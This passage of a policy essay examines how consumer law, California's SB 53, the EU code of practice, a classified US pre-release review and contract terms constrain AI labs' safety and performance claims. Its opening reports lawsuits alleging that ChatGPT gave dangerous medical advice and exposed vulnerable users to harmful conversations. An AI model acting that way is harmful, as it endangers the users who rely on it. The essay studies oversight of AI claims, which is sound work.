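States can use their own consumer protection laws. Eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations, and that OpenAI misled users about the chatbot's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The courts have yet to rule, but the cases may help show how far consumer law covers a lab's statements about safety.

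### Disclosure rules in California and the EU

California's SB 53, which lets frontier developers redact their safety documents, is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

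None of this would oblige a company to support a claim of "40% fewer errors" on everyday requests. If a lab claimed instead that its new model gives 40% less help to people trying to make biological weapons, it would have to summarise the underlying risk assessment, but not publish the prompts or explain how it had tuned the old model. Inventing the figure would be illegal, but a lab that had carelessly used a weak baseline could argue that it had acted in good faith.

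Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, with two main exceptions. A company is exempt if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that has gone through a full assessment.

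The exception for similarly safe models lets a company skip outside evaluation based on a comparison with a baseline, which can be the company's own earlier model. A small or badly designed test could therefore make a model look safe enough to qualify, and the company could skip the evaluation that might have exposed the mistake.

Companies send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The AI Office may therefore learn about the baseline and data behind a safety comparison, but customers usually won't. The chapter doesn't cover claims about ordinary errors unless those errors could cause large-scale harm.

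### The US government's secret framework

The US government also tests frontier models before release, but it publishes neither its criteria nor its results. An executive order from June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release.

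The details are in a separate document that the White House shared only with participating companies, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of its contents. The document covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, companies have to restrict their own employees' access to the model and log who uses it.

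Even the developer may learn little about its model's result, because the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor (2026) warns that developers have limited ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered. If a lab announced that its model had passed this review, outsiders would not know what the test was or how the model scored.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued in September under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the White House's AI pre-release review framework. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused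 despite a September agreement between the two sides.

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access come from companies' confidential customer lists. Others say the secrecy is justified because the framework is still changing, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported. Secrecy also protects the test questions from contamination.

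Most critics accept some of this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) argues that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a lab's safety claims, which a secret one can't do. People may also suspect that a company won approval through political connections. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out Protect Democracy's objection that the White House created the process without legislation.

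The secrecy is harder to defend because the government's AI testers may not be independent. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

The critics make the stronger case that the rules should be public, though the government is more convincing on keeping the test questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation already publishes its testing procedure and scores while keeping its problems secret. The government could likewise publish its definitions and procedures, though it might have to withhold a result that would reveal a particular weakness to attackers.

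### A buyer's right to test

A contract can either give customers the right to check an AI company's claims or forbid them from doing so. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product with a clause forbidding any "test or review" of it. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been standard wording that nobody had thought about, but less careful customers have probably signed similar ones.

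US federal agencies have more protection because government rules require them to monitor and evaluate the AI they use, and to avoid contracts that would prevent this. Before deploying a high-impact system, they must also test it in conditions that reflect real use. A large buyer could go further and ask to run the old system beside the new one for a month.

### Where the duties run out

Advertising law applies to what a company tells customers to sell a product. A research paper or system card might not count as advertising, even if it contains the same figure as the sales page. Google's 0.7% figure for AlphaEvolve began as a research result, but Google Cloud also used it in marketing, which gives the FTC a much stronger argument for asking how Google measured it. OpenAI's 46% figure for research tasks is less like an advertisement, although it could influence customers and investors.

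Enforcement also comes after the claim. The Workado case took four months from the announcement of the complaint to the final order, not counting the earlier investigation. A frontier lab may release a new model in that time, so customers would often have stopped using the old one before an order corrected the claim about it. The threat of a case may still make companies more careful, particularly if their lawyers read announcements before they are published.

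A regulator can obtain only the records that exist. The FTC's rule requires a company to have evidence for the claim it made, but that evidence could be a single spreadsheet with 25 errors in one column and 15 in the other. If the engineers deleted the results for the 26 candidates that lost, a subpoena can't recover them. California's five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of published safety documents, not the test logs behind them. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord will have the same problem if they arrive after the logs are gone. A company could avoid this by automatically saving every candidate's score and settings and the date of each test.
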